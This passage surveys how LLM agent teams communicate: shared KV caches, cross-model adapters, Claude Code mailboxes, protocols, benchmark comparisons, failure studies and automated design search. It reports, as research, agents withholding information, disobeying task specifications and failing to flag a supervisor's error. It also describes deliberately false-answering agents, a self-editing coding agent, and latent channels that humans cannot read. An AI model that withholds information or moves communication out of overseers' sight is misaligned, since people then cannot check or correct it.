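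How much of the cache the receiver needs depends on what information it already has. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, divided Qwen3-4B's cache into 288 groups and blanked out most of them. When the receiver was given a mathematics question directly, it scored 88.3% with ten groups and 91.7% with all 288. When it had to get the question from the cache, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups. The receivers in Zhang and colleagues' tests were all given the question, which may be why one layer was enough.

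Careful selection can also lower accuracy. When Liao and colleagues dropped about a tenth of the new token positions from LatentMAS's caches, accuracy stayed within one percentage point on five benchmarks but fell from 89% to 83% on function writing.

Even a reduced cache is large. In Liao and colleagues' tests of LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B, the full cache averaged about 150 megabytes for a school mathematics problem, or more than a million bits per token position. Identifying the token itself takes about 17 bits. Passing a cache is quick inside one machine, but over a slow connection it could take longer than writing and sending a sentence.

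### Partners that run on different models

Two separately trained models represent the same sentence with different numbers, so they need a translation. Chen and colleagues trained an adapter to provide one. The sender and receiver both read the same text, and the adapter learns to turn the sender's cache into the cache that the receiver computed:

error = Σ (‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖²)

Here K and V are the receiver's own keys and values, K̃ and Ṽ are the adapter's versions, and the sum covers all layers and groups. The adapter removes the sender's positional encoding before translating and adds the receiver's afterwards. Further training then adjusts the adapter to improve the receiver's answers to questions.

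The researchers trained adapters for six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the receiver could see the question, the adapters beat text on all three types of task used in training. In tests on other tasks, text did better on general knowledge for all six pairs and on medical questions for five.

The adapters did best when only the sender had seen the question. In that setting, receivers solved 82 to 91% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 19 to 57% when the sender wrote a message. But the sender could have copied the question into its message, and Chen and colleagues distinguish between sending a generated summary and forwarding the original text.

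In a later test, Chen and colleagues did forward the original text. Two agents each read a document before anyone had asked a question, and a third agent then had to answer the question using both documents. With an 8-billion-parameter sender model and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, the receiver's answers exactly matched the correct one 56% of the time when it got translated caches and 24% of the time when it got the full documents as text. They had trained the adapter on this task, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from the type of channel.

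Each adapter works in one direction between two particular models. Connecting every pair among ten models in both directions would take 90 adapters, whereas ten models that know English can already exchange messages. Transfer between model families is also less reliable. When a Mistral model passed a question to a Qwen model that had not seen it, sending the cache worked better than sending text on the three training tasks and worse on the other three.

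In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the sending model passes on cues about its reasoning instead of sharing its cache. The receiving model rebuilds these cues with its own dictionary and inserts them into its middle layers. With Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B, this method scored 1.3 to 8.6 points higher than teams that communicated in text, and generated 19 to 75% less text.

Changes in model design can also break the exchange of internal states. Qwen3.5 stores part of its context in a running state of fixed size instead of a growing cache, so Liao and colleagues had to transfer both the state and the cache. LatentMAS also worked badly with some models. Jin and colleagues found that with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 10 points lower on average than a single agent.

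All these methods need access to the internals of both models, so a developer who can reach a model only through a text interface can't use them. People also can't read the exchange directly. If a team of models that communicates in text gives a wrong answer, an engineer can look through the messages for the mistake, but interpreting a cache requires special tools.

Liu prefers latent communication when the agents work closely together, users don't need to see the message, the models share a representation or can learn to translate, and speed is important. A planner and an executor on the same server could meet all four conditions. Liu prefers human language when people need to supervise the agents or the agents belong to different organisations.

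### Words in the channel and words in training

These systems show that LLMs can coordinate without sending each other sentences. The private-list test is the clearest case, because the receiver needed the sender's facts to answer and got them from a cache.

But the models acquired their shared representations from human text. In LatentMAS, two copies of a model can use each other's numbers because they have the same weights, which come largely from training to predict human writing. Even the wordless reasoning steps use a conversion built from the model's two tables of tokens. Communication between different models depends on text more directly. Chen and colleagues' adapter learns to translate between two models by comparing what they compute from the same passage. The agents also receive their roles and questions in words.

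Latent communication therefore counts against the claim that agents need human language as a channel, but it doesn't show that they could have learned to coordinate without human language. Agents that develop signals without any human text are better evidence of whether they could, though their tasks have been much simpler.

It is also debatable whether some of these systems contain more than one agent. When the planner in LatentMAS passes its cache to a critic running on the same model, the critic continues from the planner's exact internal state with new instructions, much as a single model would if it switched roles. This is close to the merging that Lazaridou and Baroni describe. In Chen and colleagues' three-agent test, the agents read different documents and the receiver ran on a different model from the senders. This is closer to ordinary coordination, but the test needed a translator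 trained on text.

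## Agent teams in use, and automated search for better ones

The agent teams that people use for real work communicate mostly in text, along with structured data, files and code. A well-documented example is Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that lets a language model, Claude, write and run software on a developer's computer. Developers can also have several copies of Claude work as a team, though this feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how the members communicate.

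### One bug, five agents

Suppose an app closes after one message when it should stay connected. The developer asks in English for five agents to investigate different explanations and try to disprove each other's. The copy of Claude that receives the request becomes the lead. It starts the five agents, gives each a name, and writes each a brief in English. Each agent reads the project's standing instructions but not the lead's conversation with the developer, so its brief has to include anything else it needs to know.

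The lead also adds tasks to a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. Claude Code uses file locking so that two agents can't claim the same task. When an agent completes a task, the program unblocks any others that were waiting for it.

Each agent's mailbox is a file in JSON, a common format for structured data. The program checks every entry and removes any that are in the wrong format. An entry can contain ordinary prose, such as "It isn't the timeout, because the app also closes on a fast connection", or a fixed type of message, such as a request to shut down. When a teammate finishes, the program sends its final answer to the lead, which combines the findings for the developer.

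| What passes | Who exchanges it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Developer to lead | English |
| The briefs | Lead to teammates | English |
| Task status and dependencies | All agents, through the shared list | Structured data |
| Findings and objections | Teammate to teammate | English inside a JSON entry |
| Shutdown requests | Lead to teammate | Structured data |
| Changes to the app | All agents, through shared files | Code |
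| Final answers | Teammates to lead | English, sent automatically |

Claude Code uses structured data for events its designers could list in advance, such as a task being completed, and English for things they couldn't, such as why a theory about a bug is wrong.

Text also makes agents easier for people to supervise and work with. The developer can open any teammate's transcript and write to that agent directly. In one mode, a classifier reviews each message before delivery and can block it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends that people and agents work in the same threads, so that anyone can pick up where another left off. These benefits to people are good reasons to build products around text, but they don't show that the agents would fail without text.

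### A team that doesn't talk

Agents can also do complicated work without messaging each other. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They had no lead agent and no mailboxes for messages. Over two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system, with some help from an existing compiler, GCC.

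The agents coordinated through stigmergy, as ants do with trails. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file with a name like "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system, git, made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file.

The arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents began to compile Linux, which was effectively one giant test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, so that different agents found different bugs. The agents might have avoided some of the overwriting by talking to each other,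 but that could not have revealed bugs none of them had reached.

The team still relied on language. The task files had English names, and the agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches for later sessions, which started with no memory of earlier ones. So although this is good evidence that a team can work without conversation, it doesn't show that language is unnecessary.

### What protocols leave to free text

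Claude Code's mailboxes are simple to build because one company controls the software that sends and receives the messages. Agents and tools from different makers need a shared standard. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025.

MCP connects an agent to tools and sources of data, such as a calendar or a database. A server lists its tools and the inputs each one accepts. The agent's software sends a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, and the server returns the result. But the agent relies largely on each tool's description in ordinary language to decide which one to use.

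The A2A protocol connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" with its address and written descriptions of its skills. When one agent sends another a task, the protocol gives the task an identifier and a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The messages can contain text, files or structured data.

If the door robots used A2A, the second could confirm that a message belonged to the current job and contained text. But the protocol wouldn't specify whether "the left door" meant left as seen from the front or from the back. The robots' makers could add a structured field for the door's number, but they would have to agree on the numbering, and on a new field for each new kind of fact.

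The free text strongly affects how well such systems work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that poor tool descriptions can lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach. Anthropic had an agent try a faulty MCP tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

Finding a partner can also depend on wording. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have private information and work for different people. It lists "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability" among the failures that can arise only when agents are separated in ways like these.

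Strict formats cause failures, particularly with weaker models. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team system that required a model to list the agents it recruited in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors left the team without a final answer and accounted for 22% to 57% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

### When a team beats a single agent

If talking is useful, a team that talks should do better than one that doesn't. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

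- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, the agents report to a lead.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- In a hybrid team, the agents report to a lead and can also talk among themselves.

The study tested 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark, and gave every system the same total token budget. The table shows average success for the single agent and the best and worst kinds of team.

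| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams did best when they could split the work. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read company filings, a third could assess the effect on operations, and the lead could combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put six blocks in a grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. The third agent could have immediately found everything the first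 two contributed. This fits Pynadath and Tambe's result for agents that all see the whole state.

Across all six benchmarks, the independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time, while the three kinds of team that exchanged messages succeeded 45.2% to 47.7% of the time. The teams that exchanged messages did only about as well as a single agent with the same budget, which succeeded 46.6% of the time. Some of the benefit of exchanging messages probably came from checking answers, because no agent in the independent teams compared the answers before the program joined them.

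Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks. In workplace tasks, however, a single agent scored 62.9% and the best team still did better. The statistical effect behind the rule was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

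Deployed agent teams often use many more tokens than a single agent. Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends out several others to search the web, scored 90.2% higher on an internal test than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. Anthropic found that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from extra computation. The searching agents couldn't coordinate with one another and could only report to the lead.

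Coordination becomes expensive as teams grow. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the average number of turns T that a team of n agents took:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent may have too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though total use kept rising as agents joined. Those figures don't measure quality. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five agents for most work in Claude Code.

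### How many failures are failures of language

A team can fail because its messages are ambiguous, but also because it plans badly or doesn't check its work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs by seven team systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. They developed the categories by first studying 150 records closely.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
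|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

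The most common failure in the second category can happen to an agent working alone, so the category doesn't measure how often communication failed. Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%) most directly concern the exchange of information, and together they make up just under 10% of the total.

Even these weren't mainly problems with English. In one case, a supervising agent told another to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent had read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. It could have told the supervisor about the mistake in one short sentence but didn't, so a better language would not have helped.

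Cemri and colleagues note that agents can misunderstand each other even when they share a language, so standard message formats such as MCP and A2A often aren't enough. They suggest that an agent also needs to work out what its partners need to know.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its research system. Early versions of the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic improved the results by having the lead specify each agent's objective, output format, sources and limits. The lead could already have written all this in English, and a brief in any other code would also have needed to include the years each agent should cover.

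Some failures depend on the form of the message. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent teams, describes four faults that can occur when one agent hands information to another: data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. Referential drift, in which agents come to mean different things by the same expression, is a weakness of ordinary language. If agents used a unique identifier for each file and customer, they would not have to rely on a phrase like "the latest version", which can refer to two different files. But identifiers would not supply missing data or give an agent a skill it lacked.

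Kim and colleagues counted misread messages, conflicts over tasks and differences in agents' beliefs about the current state as coordination failures. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones, compared with 18.3% for accumulated numerical errors in both. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication arrangements, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%.

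Agents still fail to confirm shared facts in more recent research. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) classified failed runs by teams of identical models in puzzles and planning tasks. The most common error, with 109 cases, was moving without confirming the layout. In another 78 cases, agents gave incomplete information about an object or relationship, and in 64 they stated wrong counts without confirming them. These classifications are somewhat uncertain. When four experts judged whether agents had properly established the facts, their agreement was only 0.398, where 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached 0.88 on a similar scale.

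Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) plausibly explains some of these failures. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Both arrangements can use English, so the difference seems to come from how well the models manage a relationship with a partner.

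### How programs search for better teams

People designed all the teams described so far. Since 2024, researchers have also built programs that search for better designs. Each program proposes a team, runs it on test tasks, records its score, and uses the results to choose what to propose next. This kind of search is the closest existing counterpart to selection acting on all the connections between machines.

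*GPTSwarm* (2024), by Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues, represents a team of agents as a network. Each node performs an operation, such as querying a language model, and each link passes one operation's output to another. Seven agents have 42 possible one-way links, which can be combined in about 4.4 trillion ways, although GPTSwarm excludes combinations that contain loops.

The program doesn't try them all. It gives each possible link a probability, draws M networks G₁ to G_M using those probabilities, and measures each one's score u(Gᵢ). It then adjusts the probabilities θ by the rule

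new θ = old θ + α × (1/M) Σ u(Gᵢ) ∇ log p(Gᵢ)

Here p(Gᵢ) is the probability of drawing network Gᵢ, ∇ log p(Gᵢ) is the direction to change θ to make that network more likely, and α controls the size of the change. Suppose a link has a probability of 0.5, and the program draws two networks, one with the link that scores 0.8 and one without it that scores 0.4. For this link, ∇ log p is 1/0.5 = 2 when it is present and −2 when it is absent. Multiplying each value by its network's score and averaging gives ½ × (0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 2) = 0.4. If α is 0.1, the link's probability rises by 0.1 × 0.4 to 0.54.

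In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues mixed truthful agents with agents instructed to give false answers. Using only the team's score, the search learned to cut the links from the false ones.

Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune searched a much larger space in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). Their candidates were computer programs, which could contain any number of agents connected in any way. The search worked as follows:

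1. An archive starts with a few designs by people, along with their scores.
2. A language model, GPT-4, reads the archive, describes a new idea in English and writes the code for it.
3. The model reviews its own proposal for novelty and mistakes, and revises it.
4. The system tests the program, and the model tries to repair any errors.
5. The new design and its score go into the archive, and the process repeats.

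After 30 rounds, the best design for a set of mathematics problems scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best human-made design. In reading comprehension, the score rose from 65.8 to 79.4 out of 100. Each run cost about $300, or $500 for a set of visual puzzles. The agents in these designs used GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger model.

Hu, Lu and Clune point out that the programming language they use is Turing-complete, so the search space contains every possible agent system. As with logic gates, we can infer little from this about what the search will find. In 30 rounds it can test only about 30 designs, and GPT-4 chooses them based on what it judges promising.

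Later methods reduced the cost of running the teams. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025), Guibin Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to assemble a different team for each question from ready-made parts, such as step-by-step reasoning, debate and self-correction. It might use a single model for an easy question and a debate for a hard one. These teams cost 6 to 45% as much to run as earlier ones, including hand-built teams, and scored 0.54 to 11.82% higher. However, the method can only rearrange parts that its designers supplied.

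*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is closer to biological evolution. It begins with one coding agent, which edits its own code to produce variants. Each variant that still works joins an archive and may become a parent, even if it scores worse than others. After 80 rounds, success on a benchmark of real software bugs had risen from 20% to 50%, about as good as the best comparable human-designed open-source agent. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. As in the Avida experiments, the best agent's ancestors included some that scored worse than their parents. But each candidate was a single agent, so the search improved tools and working methods and did not change who communicates with whom.

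### Searches that use language

In these searches, variation and selection produced better designs than people had, at least on the benchmarks tested. But the searches still depend on language. In two of them, a language model writes the new variants, drawing on what it learned from human text and code. Selection depends on the source of its variants here, as it does with Ellen's self-maintaining machinery.

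GPTSwarm's search over links is a partial exception, because it samples links at random and adjusts their probabilities by arithmetic. Guibin Zhang and colleagues' network also chooses parts without writing proposals in English. But the agents in both systems are language models that read and write text, so a search over links can find which agents should communicate but gives them no way to do so except through text.

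Even a search over all possible programs can't connect one language model's internal states to another's if the programs can reach the models only through a text interface. Hu, Lu and Clune's search had this limit. It could have produced an abbreviated code for its agents to write to one another, but its results can't show that text is a better channel than a direct connection, because the search could not test one.

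To make that comparison, a search would have to vary the channel as well as the links between agents. Candidates might pass sentences, program code, lists of numbers or KV caches, and the search would keep whatever worked best for the resources it used. Jin and colleagues' cache-sharing teams come closest, since GPT-5.2 assembled them automatically, but the designers had already chosen the cache as the channel.
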